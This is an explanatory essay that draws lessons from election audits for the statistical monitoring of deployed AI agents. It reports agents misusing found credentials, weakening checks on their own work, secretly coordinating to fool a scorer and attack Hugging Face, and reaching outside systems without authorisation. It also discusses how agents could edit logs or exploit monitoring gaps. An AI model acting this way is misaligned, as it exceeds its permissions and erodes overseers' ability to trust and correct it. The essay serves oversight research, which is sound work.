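# What election audits and election forensics teach about monitoring deployed AI agents

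## How elections are checked and how AI agents are monitored

An election audit is an examination of an election's records after the voting, usually to find out whether the machine count produced the right winner. Election forensics is the statistical study of published vote counts for patterns that honest voting and counting would rarely produce. Both developed because someone may have a reason to cheat, software does most of the counting, and there isn't time to check every vote by hand.

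Companies that deploy AI agents face a similar difficulty. An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, and a large company may have tens of thousands of them running at once. Other AI systems do nearly all of the checking. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, argue that auditors should treat this as a statistical problem. Because tests before release give a narrow view of how a system behaves in use, they propose that auditors keep estimating the risk that it is breaking its constraints. Election officials have long had to solve a similar problem in public, while the losing candidates watch.

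### From a ballot to a certified result

Procedures differ between countries and American states, but in most of the United States a ballot takes roughly the same path. A voter arrives at a polling station, which serves a small district called a precinct, and gives their name. A poll worker finds the name in the poll book, which lists the registered voters. The worker then records the check-in and hands over a blank ballot. The voter fills in an oval beside each chosen candidate and feeds the sheet into an optical scanner. The scanner interprets the marks, adds the votes to its running totals and drops the paper into a locked box. Some newer scanners also save their interpretation of each sheet, called a cast-vote record.

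When the polls close, the staff do some arithmetic. The number of voters who checked in should match the number of ballots cast, and the cast, spoiled and unused ballots should add up to the number that the elections office delivered. Then they seal the ballots and the scanner's memory card for the journey back to that office. From there on they keep a chain of custody, which the EAC's *Guide to the Canvass* defines as a record of each person who handles an item, when it changed hands and why. (The EAC is the Election Assistance Commission, the federal agency that supports local election offices.)

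The EAC's *Election Results, Canvass, and Certification* (2026) points out that the totals shown on television on election night are unofficial, even when the screen shows every precinct reporting. In some states mail ballots are still arriving. Officials also have to rule on provisional ballots, which people cast when a poll worker could not confirm their right to vote. They do this during the canvass, a review over the following days. They also compare the number of voters with the number of ballots again, this time precinct by precinct, because the county's totals would still balance if two hundred voters received a neighbouring precinct's ballot.

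Most states also require an audit of the count. Officials certify the result by attesting in writing that it is a true and accurate account of the votes. Local certification typically comes between 1 and 30 days after Election Day, according to the EAC's *Guide to Election Certification*, and some states hold their audit only after certification. A recount is a separate procedure in which officials count every ballot in the contest again. A very close margin, a candidate's request or a judge's order can trigger one, and the official result may change, as the EAC's *Why do election results change after election night* explains.

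Officials keep paper ballots because they cannot tell from a scanner's totals whether someone has tampered with its software. Appel and Stark explain in *Evidence-Based Elections* that a voting machine runs on millions of lines of code, some of which will contain flaws that an intruder can use. Even a machine kept off the internet is vulnerable, because before each election someone has to load the list of contests and candidates from a memory card or USB stick, which can also carry malicious software. An altered program could then shift votes from one candidate to another without voters or officials seeing anything unusual. Scanners that have not been tampered with are very accurate. In Minnesota's 2008 Senate election, with 2.4 million votes cast, the machine totals agreed with the hand recount to 99.99%.

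### Three kinds of check

Officials audit ballots to find out whether the reported winner really won. The best-developed method is the risk-limiting audit. Officials first set a risk limit, the largest chance they will accept of confirming a wrong winner. They then check randomly drawn ballots until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough or they have counted every ballot by hand, which corrects the result if it was wrong. In California's 2018 primary for governor, John Cox took the second of two places on the November ballot by 618,215 votes, out of about 7.06 million ballots. Appel and Stark calculate that an audit with a 5% risk limit would have needed about 80 ballots from the whole state, if officials could compare each one with its cast-vote record and found no errors. The method dates from 2007, and by 2020 four states required it by law. The risk limit holds only if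 the paper ballots are genuine, so officials may confirm the wrong winner if someone swapped or forged ballots before the audit.

Researchers in election forensics usually never touch a ballot. They take the published turnout and vote totals for thousands of precincts and test whether the counts look natural. A group of stations where almost everyone voted, and almost all for the same candidate, would draw attention; so would totals that end in zero too often. The great advantage is that outsiders can do this without anyone's permission, from another country and years later. The drawback is that an odd pattern may have an innocent cause, while a careful cheat may leave no pattern at all, so the work produces suspicion more readily than proof. (The "forensic audits" that activists demanded after the 2020 American presidential election are a different matter. The phrase has no agreed meaning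 among election officials.)

Parties, civic groups and foreign missions send observers to polling stations to see whether the staff check names, whether the ballot box was empty at the start, and whether anyone is pressuring voters. Where state law permits, observers may also attend the canvass and ask questions, and in some places they can challenge individual ballots. They learn only about conduct at the places they visit, while they are there. Misconduct may move to a station without an observer.

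None of these checks can replace the others. A voter whose employer has threatened her still marks a valid ballot, so an audit will count it as correct, and only someone in the room might notice. An observer can't tell a corrupted scanner from a sound one, but comparing its count with the paper ballots will expose the problem. And if officials invent a precinct's total and then refuse to open the boxes, the published figures may be the only evidence anyone can examine.

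### What an agent does and what its log contains

An AI agent is built around a language model, a program that learned from large amounts of text and produces more text in response to its input. A model alone can only write text, so developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account, and running it in a loop. Each time through the loop, the model writes a tool call, which is a request to use a tool, and ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer or someone stops it.

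Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find out why a nightly sales report has stopped arriving. The agent lists some files, opens the script that builds the report, runs it and gets an error because its account can't access one of the databases. It searches further, finds a colleague's password in an old settings file, logs in with it and repairs the script. It then tells the engineer, correctly, that the report works again.

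The full record of that job is called a session; the technical literature also uses "transcript" and "trajectory". It contains the engineer's request, the company's standing instructions, every tool call word for word, whatever each call returned, and the closing message. In many systems it also includes the model's written reasoning between steps. An engineer who reads only the closing message will not learn about the password. A reviewer who reads the whole session can find it, but has to notice one line among perhaps several hundred and know whether the company allows agents to use other people's credentials. If the company does not, the session contains a violation, which is something a careful human reviewer would judge to break the rules set for the agent.

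### Review after the fact

People cannot read everything AI agents produce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, worked six hours interactively for every hour employees worked. The paper estimates that even non-technical staff would need half their working week just to read what their own agents produce.

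An automated monitor, usually a language model, therefore reads the sessions first and flags those that look suspicious. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from GovAI, a research institute that studies AI governance, describes how leading AI companies monitor the agents they use internally. Further automatic filters may discard some flagged sessions before a human sees them. Human reviewers examine the rest, judge whether the behaviour is really a concern and decide what to do about it.

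Engineers call such monitoring "offline" because it happens after the agent has acted. Some companies also run monitors that can block an action before it takes effect. These generally stop one action at a time, and the agent can try another way, so it matters a lot how quickly a person steps in. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had found a route to an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but shutting the run down took another two and a half hours.

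Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, collected the public figures on how much activity passes through such systems. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time. The company's monitors flagged roughly 100,000 sessions a week, and people read about 50 of those. Anthropic does not publish the total number of sessions, but it reports that the monitors flag one or two in every thousand. From this, Pistillo and colleagues infer a total of 50 to 100 million a week on its most-used internal platform alone. By that estimate, people read one session in every one to two million. OpenAI's figures are less recent and cover only coding work inside the company. IT Brief UK, a trade publication, reported that OpenAI's monitor had reviewed tens of millions of sessions in five months and raised about 1,000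 alerts of moderate severity, many of which came from the company's own deliberate tests.

Customers run many more agents than the developers themselves do. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that Codex, an agent that began as a coding tool, had over 5 million weekly users at the start of June. *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that by October Codex and a sister product, ChatGPT for Work, together had more than 40 million. These are counts of people, and one person may run several agents at once.

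Human review of a session can also take far more time and money than human review of a ballot. Appel and Stark estimate that fetching a particular ballot and copying down its votes in two or three contests takes about two minutes. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research went through roughly 1,300 sessions and 1.2 million entries that agents had left on a message board. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that their planned two days on site became six, and that the AI assistance they used cost about $400,000. That was a detailed investigation of a serious incident, so routine review should take much less time and money, but two minutes seems too short for a session of several hundred steps.

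Fifty sessions a week is not necessarily too few, since eighty ballots could have settled California's primary. The larger difference is in how the samples are chosen. California's auditors would have drawn their eighty ballots at random from all seven million, while Anthropic's reviewers read sessions that a monitor has already flagged. The reviewers therefore learn whether those flags were justified, but very little about the tens of millions of sessions that the monitor let pass.

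### How the two sides correspond

The table pairs the main parts of an election with their nearest equivalents for AI agents. A deployment, in the second row, is one setting where agents use the same tools and follow the same rules, such as a company's internal coding platform.

| In an election | Among AI agents | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Ballot | Action, such as one tool call | A ballot offers a short list of choices, and a reader can interpret it without seeing any other ballot. The meaning of an action often depends on the rest of the session. |
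| Precinct | Deployment | A precinct has a list of registered voters and a closing time. A deployment may have neither, and agents can sometimes start further agents. |
| Paper record | Session log | Voters mark the paper by hand, and no software can change the marks afterwards. Software writes the log, sometimes on machines that the agents can reach. |
| Scanner's reading of a ballot | Monitor's verdict on a session | Officials can check a scanner against marks that people mostly read alike. Careful reviewers may disagree about a session. |
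| Reported result | Claim that the agents kept the rules | The law defines what winning means, and a few miscounted ballots rarely change the winner. Rules for agents are often vague, and a single violation may do serious harm. |

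## Choosing a claim that an audit can confirm

A company cannot audit the statement that its agents behave well, because nobody has specified how many bad sessions would make it false. Election law gives officials a precise claim to audit, which is that a particular candidate won. People who audit agents have to write their own claim, and the number of sessions they must read depends largely on how they word it.

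### Why officials check the winner and not the tally

In a risk-limiting audit, the outcome of an election is the winner or winners. *Risk-Limiting Tallies* (Jamroga, Roenne and colleagues, 2019) explicitly excludes the precise tally from this definition. Officials could confirm an exact tally only by checking every ballot, because one misread oval would make it false, and scanners nearly always misread a few.

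Hall, Miratrix and colleagues (2009) describe how this changed the method in *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California*. Earlier statisticians asked how many ballots officials must check to have a good chance of finding at least one error when the result is wrong. But officials who check a fair number of hand-marked ballots will find an error even when the result is right, and they then have no rule for whether to stop. Hall and colleagues instead ask whether the auditors would probably have found more errors than they did if the wrong candidate had won.

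The auditors presume that the reported winner lost, and they check ballots until that is very hard to believe. If they presumed the winner had won, a lack of evidence would count in the result's favour. Suppose that 10,000 people voted and the scanners counted 4,000 votes for the winner and 3,500 for the runner-up. Each time a scanner credits the winner with a ballot marked for the runner-up, the gap grows by two votes, so 250 such errors, affecting only 2.5% of the ballots, could have produced the whole lead. An official who drew five ballots at random would then have an 88% chance of finding no errors.

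In that example the margin is 500 votes out of 10,000 ballots, or 5%. Lindeman and Stark (2012), in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, call this the diluted margin because they divide by all the ballots cast, including any without a valid vote in the contest. If the margin is *m* and the wrong candidate won, the scanners must have misread at least *m*/2 of the ballots. The chance that *n* random ballots include no misread ones is at most (1 − *m*/2)ⁿ, which falls to 10% when *n* is about 4.6/*m*. For a comparison audit with a 10% risk limit, Lindeman and Stark give a slightly larger figure, 4.8/*m*, if the auditors find no discrepancies. With this larger sample, a single ballot wrongly switched to the winner does not force a full hand count.

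This works out to 48 ballots for a margin of 10%, 480 for 1% and 4,800 for 0.1%. The number of ballots cast affects the sample size only through the margin. Discrepancies make the sample larger but don't necessarily prevent auditors from confirming the claim. At a 10% margin, the auditors need 14 more ballots if the scanner missed a vote for the loser, and 70 more if it gave that vote to the winner. In Merced, California, in 2011, auditors confirmed a mayor's election with a margin of about 2.7% by checking 198 of 7,120 ballots, all of which matched.

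A 10% risk limit means that if the reported winner actually lost, there is at most a 10% chance that the final winner is the wrong one. Lindeman and Stark point out that the limit applies only in that case, though people sometimes read it as the overall chance of a wrong winner. If the reported winner did win, the audit can't do any harm, because only a full hand count can change the result.

### Three claims about a fleet of agents

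No law sets the number of violations a fleet of agents may commit, so somebody has to pick a threshold. For one week's sessions on one company's platform, the claim could be that fewer than 1% contain a violation, that fewer than 1 in 100,000 do, or that none do. As in an election audit, the auditor presumes that the claim is false. People then read randomly drawn sessions in full. We assume for now that they recognise every violation.

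The arithmetic is a little simpler than for ballots, since a session either contains a violation or doesn't. If 1% of sessions contained one, the chance that *n* randomly chosen sessions were all clean would be 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at 299 sessions. About 300 clean reviews support the first claim with 95% confidence, the equivalent of a 5% risk limit. As a rule of thumb, the number of clean sessions an auditor needs is three divided by the rate in the claim. Fifty clean sessions would rule out only rates above about 6%.

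A true claim can still fail this test. If 0.5% of sessions contained a violation, a random sample of 300 would be clean only 22% of the time. An auditor who expects a few violations should plan a larger sample, about 475 sessions to allow for one violation or 630 for two. An auditor who instead keeps extending the sample until the claim passes will confirm too many false claims, unless the test allows for repeated looks at the data.

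Some real fleets would fail to meet the first claim. Transluce, an AI research organisation, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Its paper *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) reports that on a public dataset, 1.9% of sessions contained a severe case of an agent weakening the checks on its own work. This figure is an estimate, because another AI model judged the sessions using written criteria that the researchers had refined by hand. Almost half of the severe cases came from one user, perhaps because that user's instructions contained explicit rules about code review. Many other sessions had no review step for an agent to evade. A company could therefore lower its rate by adding thousands of trivial sessions, so a fairer claim would cover only the sessions where the rule applied.

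For the second claim, the auditor needs about 300,000 clean reviews. People at Anthropic read fifty sessions a week, and at that rate the reviews would take 115 years. At fifteen minutes per session, they would take one person around 37 years of full-time work. Election officials with a margin that thin would count every ballot by hand, but reviewing every session by hand is impractical on the Anthropic platform described earlier, which may handle 50 million sessions a week.

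For each claim, the table shows what an auditor would have to read to confirm it and how many violations 50 million sessions could still contain if it were true.

| Claim | Clean random reviews needed for 95% confidence | Violating sessions the claim allows |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 30 | Just under 5 million |
| Below 1% | 300 | Just under 500,000 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | Just under 50,000 |
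| Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | Just under 500 |
| None | 47.5 million | 0 |

The threshold determines how much review an audit needs, so a company that wants an easy audit can choose a weak claim. Even if thirty reviews find no violations, millions could remain. The company should base the threshold on the harm that violations could do, and set it before anyone looks at the sample.

The last row needs explaining. Suppose that reviewers read a random 0.2% of the sessions, which would be 100,000 a week and far more than people read now. If exactly one session contained a violation, they would have a 0.2% chance of drawing it. If 1,000 did, they would have about an 86% chance of drawing at least one, and if 1,500 did, about 95%. A sample of this size could therefore easily come back clean even if there were several hundred violations. If only one session contained a violation, reviewers would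 have to read 95% of all sessions to have a 95% chance of finding it.

Random sampling can therefore confirm a claim about a rate, but it cannot confirm that no catastrophic act occurred. It could disprove that claim if the reviewers happened to draw the session containing the act. This limit may be tolerable for most rules, because one more rude email or skipped test changes little, but it matters a great deal when one agent could delete a hospital's records.

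For acts like that, a company needs either a barrier that makes them impossible or a check that covers every session. An automated monitor can read every session, but people then have to measure how many violations it misses. Sometimes a narrower claim makes a much simpler check possible. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations in which agents could change a database, for example by cancelling a flight. A short program compared whether the task called for a change with whether the agent made one. Human reviewers read 120 of the conversations and confirmed 11 forbidden changes, all of which the program had caught. The program works only if somebody has listed in advance which tasks call for a change, and it cannot detect whether an agent made the right change when one was called for. Within those limits, a company could run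 it on every session.

### Action, session or group

The auditor also has to decide what unit to sample. In elections, smaller units are better. Lindeman and Stark point out that 100 random ballots can be almost as informative as 100 random precincts, each with hundreds of ballots to count. For AI agents, single actions might therefore seem a better unit than whole sessions.

The saving disappears if the claim is about sessions. Suppose each session has 200 actions and each violating session contains one bad action. A violation rate of 1% of sessions is then 1 in 20,000 actions, and the auditor would need 60,000 clean actions to rule it out, the same number as in 300 complete sessions. Reviewing actions in isolation would also be less accurate. For example, a login looks the same whether the agent received the password from its user or found it in a colleague's old settings file. Sampling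 single actions makes sense for rules that a reviewer can apply to one action alone, such as a ban on a particular command.

Whole sessions give the reviewer that context, but a session may still be too small a unit when agents work together. In July 2026 OpenAI tested its agents' hacking skills by launching tens of thousands of them, each meant to work alone. A mistake had made some of their tasks impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages through a shared software store and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They were looking for a general way to fool the program that would score their work. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

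METR found that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for others. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of them on. METR sampled 30 sessions at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to that agent.

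A random sample of sessions would probably have revealed that something was wrong. Even if OpenAI had launched 100,000 agents, a sample of about 250 sessions would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of the 1,200. But the reviewer would have seen only a fragment of the plan. The METR investigators found the messages hard to interpret without much surrounding context, and many of the sessions ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). In other cases, each session might look innocent. One agent could copy customer records into a shared folder at its user's request, and another could publish the folder's contents at its own user's request. A reviewer who saw only one of these sessions would not see any rule being broken.

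Groups are hard to sample directly because there is no list of them. Precincts exist before the election, but these agents formed a group during the test, over a channel that nobody had meant them to have. A practical compromise is to draw sessions at random and then read any other session that exchanged messages or files with the ones drawn. This method is more likely to find larger groups. A sample of 0.2% of sessions has about a 75% chance of including at least one member of a group of 700, and a 1% chance for a group of five. The auditor should also state how the claim counts a group's violations, since the attack on Hugging Face could count as one violation or about 700.

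### Agreeing on what counts as a violation

The arithmetic so far assumes that reviewers recognise every violation. Election auditors make a similar assumption. Lindeman and Stark write that a risk-limiting audit, like a recount, assumes that each ballot is interpreted correctly, and that officials must settle the rules for interpretation before they start. The assumption is more reasonable for ballots because each has few possible interpretations and most are easy to read, although some voters leave a faint mark or rest the pen in one oval before choosing another.

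Two people can read the same agent session and the same rules and still disagree about whether the agent complied. In Im's experiment, two reviewers independently judged the 120 conversations using the company policy. They agreed 84% of the time on whether the agent had handled the request correctly, but only 65% of the time on whether it had complied with the policy. After they met to settle their criteria and judged compliance again separately, they agreed 74% of the time. Because both usually answered "compliant", they would have agreed about 63% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.31. Im was one of the reviewers and deliberately included conversations on which automated checks had disagreed, so ordinary sessions may be easier to judge.

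Reviewers found it even harder to say when someone should have stepped in. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, gave three people the same instructions and the same coding session of 56 actions. They flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions, and none was flagged by all three. One session is thin evidence, and deciding when to interrupt an agent takes more judgement than deciding whether it broke a rule.

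Other studies have measured much better agreement. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two experts sorted the outputs of phone-operating agents into safe, unsafe and failed, and agreed on 85% of the 40 borderline cases. In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three reviewers labelled 2,264 single actions and reached a kappa of 0.84, after a colleague had removed the uninformative steps. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a safety test for agents that operate computers, has a separate safety criterion for each case, and its two reviewers disagreed on only 6 of 216 sessions. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but specific criteria seem to help. A company can write such criteria for test tasks it designed, but it would struggle to write them for millions of sessions that its customers start.

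General rules can become very long and still leave hard cases. Transluce's instructions to the judge for spotting weakened checks have five steps, with lists of what does and does not count. For instance, a user authorises the agent to skip a review by answering "yes" when the agent proposes it, but not by saying "just get it done". Some sessions were still ambiguous because a user saw the agent bypass a check and simply carried on. The judge must also count a violation even if the agent later corrects it. Im's two reviewers agreed on the opposite rule at their meeting, and ignored missteps that the agent had corrected by the end. Either rule is defensible, but a session that Transluce counts as a violation could be compliant under Im's rule.

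Vadlamani and colleagues consider the lack of trusted specifications one of the main obstacles to auditing AI. They cite the dispute over COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants in American courts will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported racial disparities among defendants wrongly predicted to reoffend. The software's developer replied that the scores were equally well calibrated across racial groups. More data would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides were using different definitions of fairness.

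Disagreement between reviewers most weakens claims about very rare violations. If reviewers wrongly flagged one session in a thousand, they would report about 300 violations in a sample of 300,000 that contained none. Having a second reviewer check each reported violation removes many of these mistakes, but it doesn't catch violations the first reviewer missed. If reviewers miss half of all violations, the auditor needs twice as many clean reviews to support the same claim. Even the two *LPS-Bench* reviewers disagreed on 2.8% of sessions, nearly three times the rate in the first claim, although a safety test probably contains more borderline cases than ordinary work.

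A cautious auditor can count every disputed session as a violation. Suppose the claim is that in fewer than 5% of October sessions on a company's coding platform, the agent used a password or key that neither the user nor the company had authorized it to use. Reviewers read 1,000 random sessions, find 10 clear violations and cannot agree on 20 more. Counting all 30, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate was below about 4.1%, so the claim holds whichever reviewers were right. If clearer rules had shown that the 20 disputed sessions were innocent, the same sample would have supported a claim of below 2%.

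## Keeping a complete record that the audited system cannot change

The sample sizes in the last section are valid only if reviewers read a true and complete record. If someone altered the sessions before review, or if some never reached the log, 300 clean reviews can't support a conclusion about how the agent behaved. American election officials faced this problem with touchscreen voting machines that produced no paper record.

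### Software independence

A paperless voting machine stores each voter's choices in its own memory. *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems* (Rivest and Wack, 2006) points out that such a machine produces only one set of records. Officials can print those records and recount them, but if the software stored a vote for the wrong candidate, the printout will repeat the error. The *Report of the Auditability Working Group* from NIST, the American federal standards agency, quotes a 2007 draft standard that defines an audit as a check that records from different processes agree. A paperless machine can't be audited in this sense because all its records come from one process.

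Rivest and Wack call a voting system software-independent if an undetected fault in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome. The software may be faulty, as long as people can find out from another record whether the fault changed the winner. Systems that use hand-marked paper ballots qualify because people can count the ballots without the scanner.

The definition also has a strong form, which requires that officials be able to correct the outcome without holding the election again. They can do this if the law accepts the paper as the official ballot, but they may need a new election if the law lets them use the paper only to show that something went wrong. Rivest and Wack mention an electronic voting system that officials expected to hold 10,000 votes but that could hold only 3,000. It lost 4,400 votes, and officials had to hold part of the election again.

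Testing is a poor substitute for a second record. In parallel testing, officials cast known votes on a few machines and check the totals. Rivest and Wack doubt that this would have exposed the storage limit, which testers would have reached only by casting more than 3,000 votes. Even when a test finds a fault, officials don't know whether it affected the real votes.

An audit cannot correct for a bad record either. Suppose malicious software switches enough votes to change the winner and also writes the records that auditors will examine. With a 1% margin and a 10% risk limit, the auditors draw 480 records, find that they all match and confirm the wrong winner. Drawing 4,800 would make no difference. The chance of confirming this false result is 100%, because the risk limit holds only if the records are correct.

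### What officials check before they draw a ballot

Paper records are useful to auditors if voters could check them, nobody has changed them since, and none are missing. Officials protect them with the chain of custody described earlier. They write down the number on each container's seal when they close the container, and compare the numbers when they reopen it.

Auditors need a manifest, which lists the containers and the number of ballots in each, to find out whether any ballots have disappeared. They also use it to draw the sample. Ballot 4,212 on the list, for example, might be the 37th sheet in box 19. The manifest must not come from the voting system. If officials copied the numbers from a scanner that had skipped 300 ballots, the manifest would also be 300 ballots short, and the auditors might never discover the error. Officials should count the sheets separately and compare the total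 with the number of voters who checked in.

Before sampling starts, someone has to check the seals, the custody forms, the manifest and the comparison with the poll books. Specialists call this a compliance audit. If a box spent a night in an unlocked room, a random sample will show what the box holds now, which may not be what the voters put in it.

Even careful officials misplace a few ballots. *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* (Bañuelos and Stark, 2012) gives a rule for handling missing ballots in an audit. The auditors need an upper limit on the number of ballots cast, which they can take from the poll books. Suppose that 10,000 people checked in and the manifest lists 9,990 ballots. The auditors draw random numbers between 1 and 10,000. If they draw 9,996, which matches no listed ballot, or a listed ballot that isn't in its box, they treat it as whichever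 ballot would count most against the reported result. According to *MERGE* (2024), a proposal for in-person voting at remote locations, this is generally a vote for the strongest loser.

Bañuelos and Stark prove that under this rule the true risk never exceeds the stated risk limit. The rule adds no work if the manifest is accurate and the upper limit is exact. Otherwise it can greatly enlarge the sample. At a margin of 10%, one missing ballot that the scanner had credited to the winner would add about 70 ballots to a sample of 48. When officials know in advance how many ballots are missing from the manifest, they can instead assume that all of them went against the winner and reduce the margin before the audit starts. Bañuelos and Stark consider this needlessly severe when the mistake is in the manifest's own numbers.

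### The dispute over ballot-marking devices

A ballot-marking device is a touchscreen computer that prints the voter's choices on paper. The voter can read the printout before feeding it into a scanner. Rivest and Wack classed such systems as strongly software-independent because voters can check the paper. Critics, including Appel and Stark, reply that the paper is reliable only to the extent that voters check it. If the device prints the wrong name and the voter doesn't notice, even a perfect audit of the paper will confirm the wrong vote.

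*Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (Bernhard et al., 2020) tested how often voters notice errors on their printed ballots. In a realistic polling place, 241 people voted on real machines that the researchers had modified to put one error on every printout. Without prompting, 40% of participants looked over their printouts and only 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong. Both rates rose when poll workers asked people to check, and when participants had a written list of the candidates they were to vote for. The researchers doubted that even these higher rates would be enough to detect manipulation in a close election.

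Suppose malicious software on the devices has to erase a 1% lead among 10,000 voters. At a reporting rate of 6.6%, it must alter about 54 printouts, allowing for the voters who notice and vote again. Three or four voters would complain on average, and the chance of at least one complaint is about 97%. But the voters who complain can't prove what they touched on the screen, and a few voters in any election will touch the wrong name by mistake. Even if officials believed them, they could not correct the result, because nobody would know which of the other printouts were wrong.

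The two sides therefore disagree about whether an error is "detectable" when a voter can see it but cannot prove it to anyone else. Rivest and Wack warned in 2006 that a software-independent system quickly becomes a dependent one if voters find the checking hard. The devices do help the many voters with disabilities who cannot mark paper by hand, and they leave no ambiguous pen marks. Appel and Stark would keep them for the voters who need them and have everyone else use a pen. Touchscreen machines that print a paper trail behind a plastic window have the same weakness as the devices, since voters may not notice that the printed choices are wrong, according to Verified Voting, an American organisation that studies voting equipment.

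### What could serve as an agent's paper ballot

AI agents raise the same problem, because an agent writes much of what people read about its work. Its closing message is not evidence of what it did. For example, the closing message about the nightly sales report was accurate but left out the colleague's password.

A sincere summary can also be wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. A model that believed its instructions could have honestly reported attacking a simulated target. The tool calls are better evidence because the address a program connected to does not depend on what the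 model believed.

A log of tool calls is good evidence only if the agent can't edit it afterwards. An agent that controls its own machine could change a log stored there, so the server that runs the language model is a safer place to keep it. The exact text of every tool call passes through that server, as do the results. But if the agent writes a script and schedules it to run at midnight, the server will record the text of the script but not what it did. The recorded results may also be false if the agent has tampered with the machine that sends them.

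Software writes all of these records, so none of them is as independent as hand-marked paper. Rivest and Wack recommended against treating a second electronic copy, sent from a voting machine to another vendor's system, as independent verification, because both copies still depend on software. They also noted that independence could apply to other parts of a system, such as the hardware or the poll workers. A company can aim to make its records independent of the agent, so that the agent cannot alter them without leaving a trace somewhere it cannot reach. The auditor must still trust the company's logging software and the staff who run it.

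Engineers can use a hash chain to make changes to old log entries detectable. A hash function, *H*, turns any text into a short fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find a second text with the same fingerprint. The logging software computes a fingerprint for each entry *eᵢ* from the entry and the previous fingerprint: *hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ*₋₁, *eᵢ*). Altering an old entry changes its fingerprint and all the later ones. An intruder who controls the logging software could recompute the whole chain, so someone outside the system should save a copy of the latest fingerprint regularly, perhaps every hour.

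The chain protects only the entries already in it, just as a numbered seal protects only the ballots already in the box. A false entry gets a valid fingerprint. An action that the software never recorded leaves no break in the chain, and if logging stops, the existing entries will still pass every check.

### A manifest for sessions

An auditor needs a record from another source to find sessions that never reached the log. One such source is the provider's billing meter, which counts tokens. The auditor can compare each account's metered tokens with the tokens in its logged sessions, much as election officials compare the number of voters who checked in with the number of ballots. This comparison misses any agent that uses another company's model or a copy of the model on an unmetered server.

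Network gateways, the machines through which traffic leaves a company's network, can log outside connections no matter which model the agent uses. They don't record an agent deleting a file on its own machine. The systems that agents act on also keep records. A database may log every deletion, and an email server may log every message sent. These records cover actions that the agent's own log omits, but if an agent works through an employee's account, they may show only the employee's name.

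Comparing totals will reveal a gap, but an auditor needs a list of individual sessions to draw a random sample. The model's server could issue a number to each new session and refuse requests without one. When an agent starts other agents, their session numbers should identify the session that started them.

Anthropic initially missed one of the hacking incidents because its list of transcripts was incomplete. In July 2026 the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the search had missed a set. Staff found that set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. With a separate list of all the cybersecurity test runs, staff could have checked whether any were missing from the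 141,000.

The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. The new search covered many kinds of test and training runs, but a very large collection is not a manifest, because its size does not show what is missing.

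### How a 1% gap can overturn a claim

Suppose the meter lists 1,000,000 sessions for October but the log contains 990,000. The company claims that fewer than 1% of October's sessions contained a violation. Reviewers read 1,000 random sessions from the log and find no violations, which normally supports a violation rate below 0.3%.

An auditor who follows Bañuelos and Stark counts all 10,000 missing sessions as violations. Those sessions alone make up 1% of the total, so the auditor cannot confirm that the violation rate was below 1%. Even if people read all 990,000 logged sessions and found no violations, the true rate could still be 1%.

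A gap smaller than the threshold increases the number of sessions the auditor has to review. If the auditor knows the size of the gap in advance, they subtract it from the threshold and test the logged sessions against the remainder. With 0.5% of sessions missing, the auditor needs about 600 clean reviews instead of 300, and with 0.9% missing, about 3,000. Reviewers discover some gaps only when they open a session and find, for example, that half of the tool results are missing. The auditor should count such a session as a violation too, unless the remaining record rules one out.

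Crashes and full disks probably account for most missing sessions, so this count will usually be a large overestimate. The company can lower it by recovering the sessions or by showing from other records that the agents did nothing forbidden in them. It could also limit the claim to logged sessions, provided it states how many it left out.

Assuming that the missing sessions resemble the rest would be riskier, because an agent may be able to influence which ones go missing. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes Anthropic as admitting that a sufficiently aware AI could in principle predict some of the gaps in its monitoring, and that there are simple ways to switch the monitoring off. When the company asked its models to guess the most important weaknesses, they did not name these. That is mildly reassuring about present models, but a model that had found a gap might not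 mention it.

### Two failures at Anthropic

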